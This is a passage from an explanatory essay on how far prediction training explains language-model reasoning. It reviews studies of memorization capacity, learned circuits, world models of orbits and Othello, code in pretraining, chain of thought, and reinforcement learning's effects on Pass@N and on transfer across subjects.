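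Even at the highest of these figures, a large model is far too small to store its training data. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Chinchilla could hold about 32 gigabytes. Its 1.4 trillion training tokens compress to about 500 gigabytes, at the 2.85 bits per token calculated earlier. This comparison assumes that a result from models of at most 20 million parameters holds for one several thousand times larger, but the gap is so wide that a sizeable error would not change the conclusion.

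Morris and colleagues then trained models on ordinary web text, counting as memorized only the information a model stored about a passage beyond what a good general model would predict. While the dataset was small, the models stored individual passages. Their predictions on new text got worse as the dataset approached their capacity, then improved rapidly once it exceeded that capacity. With the largest datasets, a model was no better at reproducing the rest of a training passage than at completing a new one. The researchers theorize that a model without room for separate passages has to save space by sharing information between them. The timing fits this theory but doesn't prove it. The researchers had also removed duplicate passages, and a text that appears thousands of times in a corpus could still be worth memorizing, since storing it once saves bits at every repetition.

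Lack of room to memorize can't be the only reason networks generalize. The clock network's published dimensions imply about 226,000 weights, which could store about 800,000 bits at the rate Morris and colleagues measured. The answers to its training problems took up only 26,000 bits, so the network had ample room to memorize them, but weight decay still led it to the shorter method.

### Right predictions from the wrong structure

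Limited space and a penalty on large weights both favor patterns that cover many cases. But several patterns may fit the same data, and neither pressure ensures that a network finds the one that generated the data. Planetary orbits are a good test because astronomers found two such patterns in them. Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and also applied to new problems.

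In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems accounted for over 99.99% of the variation. The researchers then trained it further, on a limited number of examples, to predict the gravitational force on a planet. This should be easy for a network that has learned Newton's law, since the force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them.

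The force predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to search for formulas that matched them, and it returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m)), where m is one of the masses, and left out distance. The program found Newton's law every time when it was given predictions from a simple statistical method, so the test could be passed, but that method had the considerable advantage of starting from the true masses, positions and velocities. A formula search will also return something odd whenever the predictions are bad enough. The five formulas are therefore better evidence that the network had learned no law of gravitation than that it had learned a different law for each sample.

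In a smaller test, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without saying what the values represented. Most of the models' estimates of the missing values were poor, though their training text must have explained Newton's law many times. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced all three.

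Experiments with the board game Othello show more clearly what a network can fail to learn from prediction. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always chose a legal next move. But when they were trained further to reconstruct the board, they often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one. Training to predict the next move rewards a network for telling two boards apart only if the difference affects what comes next. This resembles the library cards from a single county, where a wrong rule for the check digit fitted every card in the sample.

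The incomplete structure was still useful. Vafa and colleagues tested networks on which player had more pieces on the board, a question that wasn't part of the original training. A transformer pretrained on Othello moves reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one without pretraining. Yet the pretrained transformer did no better than the other on the researchers' measures of whether a network generalizes according to the true board. Those measures evidently don't capture some of the structure that transfers.

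### Changing which structure the network finds

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that the failure on orbits depends on choices that have little to do with physics. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given every interval its own token. Before training, the tokens for neighboring intervals are no more related than any other two, so the network has to learn how the intervals are arranged in space before it can calculate a distance. Liu and colleagues found that the network had learned this arrangement only roughly, and that circular orbits came out as blurred clouds of points.

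They therefore supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors in these numbers build up as the model extends an orbit, so they added noise to the positions during training, which taught the model to tolerate them. The resulting models fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When the researchers then limited the input to the most recent positions, the model could no longer fit an ellipse to a long stretch of orbit and instead developed an internal representation of Newton's force.

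Both models predict the next position, and both learned real structure, but the context length determined which structure they learned. This counts against the view that prediction can't lead a transformer to physical laws, but it also weakens the case that better prediction alone will do so. Liu and colleagues knew the right answer and could adjust the design until the network learned it, which nobody training a model on the whole web can do for every subject.

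### From toy networks to large models

The clock network shows that ordinary training can produce an exact algorithm that nobody described to the network. It is weaker evidence about which algorithms a language model contains. Nanda and colleagues note that they studied a single circuit, that the analysis took much manual work, and that larger models use many more circuits on harder problems. The models that Nikankin and colleagues examined used a different, less tidy method for ordinary arithmetic.

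Even among toy networks, the outcome depends on the setup. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier findings that changing the architecture or training settings produces a different circuit for the same task. In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024), grokking weakened as the number of inputs to add rose from two to five. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a fuller account of how the frequencies arise during training, but only for a two-layer network without attention heads. This paper and the work on orbits explain the toy results better, but neither tests them at the scale of a commercial model.

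The long delay before generalization is probably the result that transfers least to language models. The clock network went through a few thousand examples 40,000 times, while a language model typically reads most of its corpus once or a few times. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough data, the delay disappeared, and the training and test losses fell together.

The methods transfer better than the particular circuits. Exchanging Texas for California directly measured how widely one procedure applies. Researchers could repeat the exchange with counties, provinces or invented countries until it stopped working, which would show where a skill falls between a single memorized fact and a fully general procedure.

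## Does training on code improve reasoning outside code?

Models that compress code well usually write it well too, but the compression argument also depends on code training building skills that carry over to tasks unrelated to programming. A program is a procedure written out in full, so if any kind of text teaches general procedures, code should. Researchers can test for this transfer without tracing circuits, by training models on different amounts of code and comparing their scores on non-programming tasks.

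The idea that training on code improves reasoning outside code spread in 2022, when Yao Fu and Tushar Khot suggested that code was partly responsible for the better reasoning of OpenAI's later GPT-3 models (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024, *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*). Developers have since raised the share of code in their training data. Code made up 4.5% of the pretraining mixture for Llama 2 and 17% for Llama 3, according to *To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025).

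### What a program makes explicit

The table sets a word problem beside a program that solves it.

| Word problem | Program | Value of `loaves` |
|---|---|---|
| Loaves cost $3 each. | `price = 3` | not yet set |
| A baker starts the day with 40. | `loaves = 40` | 40 |
| She sells 12, | `loaves = loaves - 12` | 28 |
| then bakes half as many as she has left. | `loaves = loaves + loaves / 2` | 42 |
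| What is her stock worth now? | `print(price * loaves)` | 42 |

The answer is $126. Each line of the program names the quantity it changes, whereas a reader of the word problem has to work out that "half as many" means half of 28. The value of `loaves` changes twice, so anyone following the program has to track its current value. The last line also depends on a price from the first line, and in real software two such lines can be thousands of lines apart.

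*At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2023) diagrams such dependencies in a short function that calculates an average. The paper suggests that a model exposed to many of them implicitly learns chain of thought, or working through intermediate steps before answering. This is a conjecture from reading samples of code. A model can predict a program's text without doing all the work of running it, because `loaves` is the likely word after `price *` whatever number it stands for. Training rewards a model for calculating 126 only when that result appears in the text, as it often does in notebooks and tutorials that mix code with explanation.

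### Adding code to pretraining

Ma and colleagues compared two models with 2.6 billion parameters. One was trained on 100 gigabytes of mostly Chinese text, and the other on a similar 100 gigabytes plus 50 gigabytes of Python. The model trained with code scored higher on analogies (36.1% against 32.2%) and legal questions (28.7% against 27.0%), and about the same on science questions. It also scored higher on logic (40.9% against 36.4%), but all the reported logic scores are multiples of 1/22, so this gain apparently comes from one question.

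A more basic flaw in the comparison, which Petty and colleagues point out, is that the model with code trained on about 42 billion tokens and the other on about 26.5 billion, so extra training could explain the gains. Ma and colleagues' test of a later training stage is fairer because it fine-tunes the same base model on instructions with and without code examples. Code raised the legal score by 0.9 points but lowered the analogy score by 1.8 and the science score by 1.0.

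Aryabumi and colleagues trained models of 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each, with code shares from 0 to 100%, and tested them on reasoning tasks in ordinary language. The model trained on 25% code scored highest, beating the one trained without code by 3.4% in relative terms, which would raise a score of 50% to 51.7%. Knowledge scores fell by 3.4% at 25% code and by 31% at 75% code.

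The timing of the code mattered more than the amount. The table compares training on text alone with three schedules that include code, all using about 400 billion tokens.

| Schedule | Approximate code share | Relative gain in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Half code, half text throughout | 50% | 3.2% |
| Half code, then mostly text | 30% | 8.2% |
| All code, then mostly text | 55% | 8.8% |

The first and last schedules contain similar amounts of code, but finishing on text gave a much larger gain. Code also helped in a short final stage on high-quality data, where reasoning improved by 3.6% with 20% code and didn't improve without code.

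For each mixture of code and text, Petty and colleagues trained 374-million-parameter models from five random starting points. In one set of runs, they held the total at 132 billion tokens, so more code meant less text. In another, they kept all the text and added code, then compared the results with models given the same amount of extra text instead.

Models trained on more code did better at arithmetic, especially with longer numbers, though when the total amount of training data was fixed, the benefit peaked at 40 to 50% code. They were also better at translating sentences into logical notation when the sentences combined familiar parts in new ways. On the harder cases in one such test, a line fitted to the scores rises by 14.7 percentage points from no code to all code. But more code lowered scores on turning active sentences into passive ones, on general knowledge, and on working out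 what a speaker implies.

To find the overall effect, Petty and colleagues fitted a line relating code share to score for each non-code task in BigBench, a collection of 204 varied tasks. They then shuffled the code shares to see what slopes chance would produce. The real slopes varied more than the shuffled ones (p = 0.0002) and had a higher upper quartile (p = 0.006), but their average was not significantly different. These results support the conclusion that code changes which tasks a model is good at, which is narrower than Petty and colleagues' claim that code is helpful on balance.

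### Newer mixtures and larger models

Modern pretraining corpora contain much more mathematics and worked explanation than the web text in these experiments, so code may have less to add. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* with a carefully filtered corpus of 10 trillion tokens. They removed standalone programs but kept documents that mix code with explanation. To fill the gap, they expanded the other sources, including mathematics, in proportion.

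Their main models were mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. On average, the model trained with code scored 14.4% lower on mathematics, in relative terms, than the model trained without it. They repeated the comparison with two smaller mixtures and two ordinary dense models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of competition problems.

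| Model | MATH500, with code | MATH500, without | OlympiadBench, with code | OlympiadBench, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 experts | 26.4 | 33.6 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| 16 experts | 24.0 | 27.0 | 14.2 | 10.8 |
| Dense, 5 billion parameters | 38.0 | 45.4 | 15.6 | 12.9 |
| Dense, 1 billion parameters | 22.8 | 25.6 | 4.2 | 0.6 |

All four models did better without the programs on MATH500 but worse without them on OlympiadBench. Zhao and colleagues describe the results as consistent, even though they report that their main model did much better on OlympiadBench without the programs. The evidence that code hurts performance on difficult mathematics is therefore weaker than the average suggests.

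On the MATH500 problems, programs helped less than the text that replaced them, which gave the model without programs more mathematics to learn from. That is the relevant comparison for a developer with a fixed budget, but it doesn't show that programs damage mathematical reasoning. Nor does the result contradict Aryabumi and colleagues, whose models without code also lacked documents that mix code and prose, such as the programming questions and answers on Stack Exchange. Zhao and colleagues kept these mixed documents in every model, and suggest that they account for part of the benefit that earlier studies credited to code.

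None of these experiments shows what happens at commercial scale. VentureBeat reports that cost kept Aryabumi and colleagues from testing very large models, though they expected their findings to hold. Their code-trained models ranked in the same order at 2.8 billion parameters, but they don't describe a comparison with text alone at that size. Zhao and colleagues' largest dense model had 5 billion parameters, and their training runs were shorter than the size of their corpus implies. The runs took 24,000 steps of 2,048 sequences, or about 0.4 trillion tokens if each sequence had 8,192 tokens.

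### Procedures, clean data or familiar formats

Where training on code does help, there are several possible explanations, and they make different predictions. The model could be learning procedures that transfer to other tasks. Code could also simply be cleaner than web text, since programmers test and correct it, or it could help only on benchmarks that resemble code.

Cleanliness alone doesn't explain the effects of code, because cleaner data should help with most tasks as long as the model still gets enough ordinary text. In Petty and colleagues' runs with added code, every model still got the full 132 billion tokens of text. Compared with models given extra text instead, those given code did better on the harder logical translations but worse on passive sentences.

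The quality of the code does matter. When Aryabumi and colleagues trained models only on code, replacing a tenth of it with verified Python problems raised reasoning scores by 9%. But those problems may have helped for another reason, because their creators started from written problem statements and the data may have paired words with code.

The two language tasks that Petty and colleagues used also bear on whether code helps only with tasks that resemble it. Both require a model to recombine familiar words and structures. In one, the model turns "A hedgehog ate the cake" into something close to `eat(agent = hedgehog, theme = cake)`, which looks like a line of code. In the other, it produces an English sentence. Code helped only with the first. The models got better at assigning roles such as agent and theme, not just at closing brackets, since accuracy rose with the share of code while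 the proportion of outputs with balanced parentheses hardly changed. But this improvement appeared only when the output looked like code.

In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested which properties of code matter. They fine-tuned models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 120,000 programming problems with solutions in ten languages, using many altered versions of the solutions. Some changed the structure, for example by removing all spaces and line breaks. Others changed cues to meaning, by giving variables names such as `var_4`, replacing keywords with nonsense or swapping in comments from unrelated programs.

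Changing the structure did more harm than changing these cues, especially in mathematics and coding. Code with absurd or misleading comments remained competitive, which is further evidence that cleanliness is not the main cause. Pseudocode and flowcharts often worked as well as real code, except on programming tasks. Numbered steps in plain English generally did worst even though they described the same procedure, which suggests that the procedure is not all that matters.

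But Waheed and colleagues designed their rule-based changes to leave the core logic intact. Renaming `loaves` throughout a program removes a hint for human readers but doesn't change what the program computes. A better test would keep the layout and break the procedure, for instance by swapping plus and minus signs or using variables before they have values. If models learned as much from these tidy but broken programs, layout would be the likely cause. The models were also pretrained before the experiment, probably on plenty of code, so fine-tuning may only have brought out skills they already had.

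*Not All Code Is Equal* (2026) provides some evidence that the content of a program matters. It compares fine-tuning sets of 8,087 examples whose programs differ in complexity, measured by the number of logical lines or of separate paths through the code. Gains in reasoning varied between models and tests, and peaked at intermediate complexity. Programs at every level of complexity have a code-like layout, so layout alone can't explain this pattern.

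Zhao and colleagues tried to separate the effect of code-like layout in pretraining from the effect of programming itself. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish code from loose web prose and used it to select mathematical documents that resembled code. These documents had explicit steps, indentation and dense notation, but a check of a sample found no code. Replacing other mathematical text with these documents, while keeping the total amount of mathematics the same, raised scores on the MATH benchmark by 23% in relative terms. Scores on easier school problems fell by 6%, and programming scores changed by about 1%. The selected documents were also much longer and contained more steps, so the layout may not have caused the gain. Still, a model can evidently get much of the benefit attributed to code from well-organized mathematics.

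### How far the benefit spreads

Code seems to help most with tasks that have explicit steps or formal notation, and it does little for common sense about the physical world. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares nine pretraining mixtures with 25, 35 or 45% code. Among models with 1 billion parameters, a larger share of code went with lower scores on HellaSwag (r = −0.94) and PIQA (r = −0.77), which test everyday and physical reasoning. Zhao and colleagues also found slightly lower scores on both tests in their main model with code. On the harder science questions in ARC, more code went with higher scores in the first study and lower scores in the second, so the effect of code apparently depends on what else is in the mixture.

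Training on code also helps much less than training on the subject itself. When Zhao and colleagues removed the mathematics from their corpus and expanded everything else, including code, the 5-billion-parameter model's score on MATH500 fell from 38.0% to 11.6%. This agrees with Su and colleagues' finding that training on one source of text mostly helps with that source. Training on code does improve some other kinds of reasoning, but in these experiments it was a poor substitute for training on them directly. The experiments did not include reinforcement learning on programming problems, which might transfer more widely.

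## How much of multi-step reasoning comes from prediction training, and does it transfer?

Current reasoning models usually solve a hard problem by writing a chain of thought before they answer. Pretraining alone gives a model some of this ability. Jason Wei and colleagues showed in 2022 that a large model solves more word problems if the prompt includes a few examples with worked-out steps. Developers now add reinforcement learning, which rewards chains of thought that end in correct answers. If compression explains reasoning, most of the ability should already be in the base model, and the later training should mainly bring it out.

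### Why intermediate steps help

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before producing the next one. After writing down an intermediate result, it can use that result as input for further computation. This explains why writing out steps helps, but not why learning to predict text would prepare a model to write good steps.

Ben Prystawski and colleagues offer an explanation in *Why think step by step?* (2023). Text, like a person's experience, mostly puts closely related things together. Many documents give Paris as the capital of France, and many describe the oceanic climate of Paris, but fewer link that climate directly to France's capital. A model asked about the capital's climate does better if it first writes that the capital is Paris, because its training text covers both facts well.

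Suppose that weather reports mention rain and the height of a river, and that ferry notices mention the river and cancellations, but no document mentions both rain and the ferry. The river is high on 90% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. The ferry company cancels 80% of sailings when the river is high and 10% when it is low. If rain affects the ferry only through the river, then

P(cancelled | rain) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

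and the same sum for a dry day gives 0.24. A model that has to answer at once has no direct evidence about rain and ferries. It may fall back on the overall cancellation rate, which is about 49% if half the days are rainy. If it first writes whether the river is likely to be high, it can use two relationships that it has learned, and over many attempts it will predict a cancellation on about 73% of rainy days.

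Prystawski and colleagues tested this with small transformers and artificial data, in which each sample showed only a few neighbouring variables from a larger network. For pairs of variables that had never appeared together, the models made more accurate estimates when they first generated values for the variables in between. These intermediate steps helped only when the variables that appeared together in training directly influenced each other.

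This is a good case for the compression argument. The model learns each local relationship because doing so lowers its loss, and by writing these relationships out one after another, it can reach a conclusion that no document contains. But the variables in the experiment formed a fixed network with a path between them. In a hard mathematics problem, it is much less clear which intermediate result is worth writing down.

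### Facts and procedures in the training text

Laura Ruis and colleagues looked for the source of such steps in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's answer would change if a particular document had been given more or less weight in training. They applied them to 5 million pretraining documents and two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They compared factual questions with simple mathematics problems, such as finding the slope of a line.

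For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on different documents. For math problems, the influential documents rarely contained the answer. The same documents tended to influence many problems of one type, and they often showed how to solve that type with a formula or a piece of code. The models had therefore learned something more reusable than a list of answers.

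However, the problems were easy, and the documents were a small sample of the training data. We also can't tell from the result how broad each procedure is. A document explaining slopes helped the model solve other slope problems, which is the kind of generality the clock network had within modular addition.

### What reinforcement learning adds

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts rather than by copying worked solutions. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes several answers to each problem, often 16, and a program checks them. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the answers that scored above the group's average and less likely to produce those that scored below it. If all 16 answers are wrong, none is above or below average, so the model learns nothing from that group.

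The base model must therefore solve a problem occasionally before training can reinforce its correct answers. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of containing a correct answer. But practice on easier problems may raise its success rate on the hard one, so the starting rate is not a fixed limit.

Some gains from reinforcement learning clearly come from abilities the model already had. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao et al., 2025) reviews experiments in which models improved a great deal after training on a single example, or with random or incorrect rewards. A random reward contains no information about how to solve a problem. These effects are strong in Qwen models but much weaker in other families. Most of the studies below also use Qwen, so they may overstate how much latent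 ability a typical base model has.

### One attempt or a thousand

Researchers try to measure what a base model could do by letting it attempt each problem many times. Pass@N is the share of problems for which at least one of N sampled answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt,

Pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

and the score on a test is the average over its problems. Training can raise this score at N = 1 and lower it at large N. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the easy one half the time and the hard one 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises the first rate to 90% but cuts the second to zero, because the model no longer tries the unusual method that the hard problem needs.

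| Attempts (N) | Pass@N before training | Pass@N after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 57.4% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 81.7% | 50.0% |
| 1,024 | 100.0% | 50.0% |

Yang Yue and colleagues reported this kind of reversal in 2025. Their trained models did better than the base models with few attempts and worse with many. They concluded that reinforcement learning mostly raises how often a model produces correct solutions it could already find. Mingjie Liu and colleagues replied the same year that longer training can extend a model's abilities. Their models found solutions the base models missed even after many attempts, particularly on tasks the base models did badly on.

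Cheng, Hao and colleagues found evidence for both positions. On AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, their 7-billion-parameter model fell behind its base model beyond 64 attempts, but their 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead throughout. On zebra puzzles, where the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house, training raised Pass@N for both sizes. They suggest that such puzzles are rarer in pretraining text, so the base model had less relevant ability to draw on. Making the trained models' outputs more random recovered some of the lost Pass@N, so part of the loss came from less varied answers rather than reduced ability.

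A model can also score well on pass@N by guessing when N is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses include the right answer about 64% of the time. On a multiple-choice test with four options, 16 random guesses include it 99% of the time. High scores at N = 1,024 on such tests are weak evidence that the base model could reason its way to the answers. Programs that must pass a set of tests are much harder to guess.

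### Fewer strategies, and some unfamiliar ones

The most detailed comparison so far is *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026). They used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems. They did the same with Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, which had already been post-trained, and trained another copy of Qwen on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. Each run had 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 answers per problem, or about 1.6 million answers. They then sampled 1,024 answers to every test question. The table gives Qwen's results before and after the mathematics training.

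| Test | N = 1, before | N = 1, after | N = 1,024, before | N = 1,024, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

The trained model did better on all of these tests with a single attempt, but at 1,024 attempts its coverage rose on some and fell on others. The AIME results can't settle the dispute. Each year's test has only 30 questions. Coverage fell by two questions on one test and rose by two on the other, and three of those four changes depended on one to three correct answers out of 1,024 attempts.

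BoxNet, in which a model must plan how to move coloured boxes to their targets, gives clearer evidence of wider coverage. The trained Qwen model solved 51 of the 100 problems at least once, compared with 34 before training, and the version with added programming problems solved 67. Neither version had trained on BoxNet. Gemma's coverage also rose, from 16 problems to 30, although its accuracy on a single attempt fell from 9.1% to 7.3%. On one problem, Gemma went from no correct answers in 1,024 attempts to 749, which means its success rate rose from probably below 0.3% to 73%. We can't rule out that the original model would have solved the problem eventually, but such rare successes would hardly help a user.

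Training can also remove a useful method. One programming problem was to add up the differences between all pairs in a long list, which a program can do quickly by sorting the list first. Qwen solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts before training. After the training that included programming problems, it never solved the problem because every program it wrote was too slow.

To find out what had changed, Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared the strategies of Qwen and its mathematics-trained version on 240 questions from six tests, using 16 answers per question from each model. A language model described the method in each answer and grouped similar methods. Its input did not include which model had written the answer or whether the answer was correct. A second model checked the results. Answers that differed only in notation or arithmetic counted as the same strategy, while solving a problem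 by algebra counted as a different strategy from trying every case.

The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 (95% confidence interval for the decrease, 0.38 to 0.78). On one question, the base model used three methods across its 16 answers, and the trained model used the same one of those three every time. This supports Yue's view that training concentrates on what the base model already does.

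However, 487 of the trained model's 3,840 answers (12.7%) used a strategy that was absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these strategies may not be new abilities, because a strategy that the base model used 5% of the time would be absent from 16 answers 44% of the time. Comparing a second set of 16 base answers with the first would show how many apparently new strategies arise by chance. In one published example, the trained model used binary search, a standard technique for finding an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving it, in 11 of 16 answers to a question. The base model never used binary search on that question, but it had used it on another. At least in that example, training seems to have taught the model where to use a technique it already knew.

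The researchers also show mathematically that changing the frequency of existing strategies can either widen or narrow coverage. Suppose that, on some type of problem, the base model uses algebra 60% of the time, a diagram 30% and a search through all cases 10%. If training favours algebra and search equally, then in the limiting case of their mathematical model the diagram disappears and the other two keep their relative frequencies, so algebra rises to 86% and search to 14%. The trained model is more likely to solve problems that require a search, but it can no longer solve those that require a diagram.

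The derivation assumes a fixed list of strategies, so we can't use it to determine whether reinforcement learning ever adds one. The analysis of strategies also didn't include BoxNet, where coverage increased the most. We therefore can't conclude from wider or narrower coverage whether reinforcement learning can teach a model a new strategy.

### Training on mathematics, testing on everything else

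If training on mathematics improves a general ability to reason, scores in other subjects should rise too. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared over 20 reasoning models and found that many had improved in mathematics but not elsewhere. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better outside mathematics than models trained to imitate worked solutions.

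They then trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy imitated solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B, and the other used reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct final answers. Imitation raised the average mathematics score from 27.7% to 49.8%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 53.8%. On four tests that need little reasoning, including tests of following instructions and answering questions in conversation, imitation cut the average from 45.7% to 21.1%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 53.2%.

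Reinforcement learning also changed the model's predictions much less than one form of imitation did. On mathematics problems, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and trained models was 0.084 after reinforcement learning and 0.372 after imitation. We would expect such a small change if the base model already had most of what it needed. But a small average change can still alter the few tokens that determine which method the model uses, so the low divergence doesn't prove that it did.

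Cheng, Huang and colleagues later also used reinforcement learning to train the same base model on the same collection of mathematics problems, but found much less consistent transfer. The table compares the two experiments.

| Test | Huan and colleagues, before → after | Cheng, Huang and colleagues, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 |
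| HEAD-QA (medical exams) | 37.6 → 40.2 | 36.1 → 37.0 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 → 28.2 | 11.8 → 53.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 |
| HaluEval (detecting false claims) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 |

Both experiments found gains in science, programming, medicine and planning. The planning gain was much larger in Huan and colleagues' experiment (55 points) than in Cheng, Huang and colleagues' (12 points), mainly because the same untrained model started from very different scores. The two teams must have run or scored the test differently. Planning also accounts for much of the overall transfer that Huan and colleagues found. Scores on their four tests of reasoning outside mathematics rose by an average of 21 points, but by 9.5 points without the planning test, ACPBench. On the same three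 remaining tests, Cheng, Huang and colleagues found a gain of about 4 points.

The CoQA scores suggest that some apparent transfer is only a change in the form of the answers. CoQA gives a model a passage and asks simple questions about it, which a 14-billion-parameter model should answer correctly more than a tenth of the time. The model's low starting score probably reflects long or badly formatted answers, and training on mathematics may have taught it to answer briefly and stop. The form of an answer can also make a model appear to get worse. In one test of software tool use, the base model made the single correct request. The trained model made the same request but then invented further exchanges with the tool, so the scoring program marked it wrong.

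The effect also depends on the starting model. The mathematics training that raised Qwen's science score lowered Gemma's from 38.1% to 35.9%. It also lowered Qwen's score on the tool test but raised Gemma's from 43.3% to 52.6%.

### Similar subjects and distant ones

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a more negative conclusion. They used 16 tests to compare 18 models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the subjects a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in others. Results varied enormously between models. Eight of the 18 got worse even in the subjects they had trained on. Two models from the same project had trained on programming; in other subjects, the one with 7 billion parameters lost 23 points and the one with 14 billion gained 24.

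Their controlled experiment is easier to interpret. They trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems in mathematics, programming or knowledge-based subjects such as law and medicine. Training on mathematics raised mathematics scores by 3.1 points and lowered the average score in the other areas by 1.8 points. It helped with programming but hurt performance on the knowledge-based questions. Training on programming didn't help with those questions either, but training on them improved performance in mathematics.

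The results were more favourable for a different starting model, a 3-billion-parameter Llama. Mathematics training raised its mathematics scores by 6.5 points and its scores in other areas by 1.4, and both gains were statistically significant. The researchers emphasize that the gap between the change in mathematics and the change in other areas was about the same for both starting models, but the other model's scores outside mathematics fell.

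Cheng, Hao and colleagues tested training on six subjects, using 3,000 problems for each. Scores in mathematics, programming and science rose after training on other subjects, but scores on logic puzzles, predicting the output of programs, and reading tables rose substantially only after training on similar tasks. The researchers attribute the difference to pretraining, which covers mathematics, programming and science much more heavily. That explanation would fit the compression argument well, since training on almost any kind of problem could then bring out skills the base model had already learned.

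The difficulty of the tests is another possible explanation. Even within mathematics and programming, training on other subjects helped more on easier tests than on harder ones, and some of the logic tests were among the hardest. Training on harder problems didn't help more with other subjects. When the researchers kept mainly difficult mathematics problems in the training data, the score on AIME rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but the score on a set of simple programming tasks fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

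Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from which models they started with and what they counted as a different subject. Huan and colleagues started with a base model, which could gain from learning to answer in the right form as well as from learning to reason. Hu and colleagues mostly used models that had already been post-trained and so had less to gain from learning the right form. Huan and colleagues also counted science and programming as transfer from mathematics, whereas Hu and colleagues included law, finance and medicine, where a correct answer often depends on knowing a fact. Both groups found that mathematics training helped with programming, which is useful transfer but narrower than a general improvement in reasoning.

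### What to credit to the base model

Snell (2026), in *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time*, argues that pretraining alone improves performance on difficult mathematics and programming problems too slowly to reach good results at a practical scale, and that the supply of internet text is finite. One alternative is to let a model use more computation on each question, by revising its answer or by generating many candidates and having another model choose among them.

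Snell compared this approach with a model about 14 times larger, using the same total computation for each. Extra work by the smaller model generally worked better on easy questions, or when there were relatively few questions to answer. On harder questions, the larger pretrained model often did better. The Pass@N formula offers a possible explanation, since repeated attempts help a great deal when p is 10% but not at all when it is zero. Better pretraining is one way to raise p above zero. These experiments used older models, without the extensive reinforcement learning that current systems receive.

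Other results in the thesis connect later training directly to compression. Snell and colleagues tested models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining, on exam questions and school arithmetic. Fine-tuning on a task let weaker base models score above chance, but the pretraining loss at which this happened was the same for all three sizes. Further training therefore lowered the level of compression a model needed, but the model still had to reach that level.

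Imitation is a poor substitute for a stronger base model, at least across a wide range of tasks. Snell and colleagues also trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the resulting answers at least as good as ChatGPT's, but scores on tests of knowledge and skill improved little with more imitation data. Those scores rose steadily with the size of the base model. Imitation did close much of the gap when the training data targeted one narrow task.

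These findings suggest that compression explains part of how present systems reason, but not all of it. Pretraining supplies facts, procedures and at least occasional correct solutions, without which reinforcement learning has nothing to reward. Reinforcement learning then determines much of what the model can do reliably. On AIME 2025, 200 steps of it doubled Qwen's accuracy on a single attempt. The base model could find many of the same answers in a thousand attempts, but most users need a correct answer on the first, so it would be a mistake to credit compression with the whole improved score.

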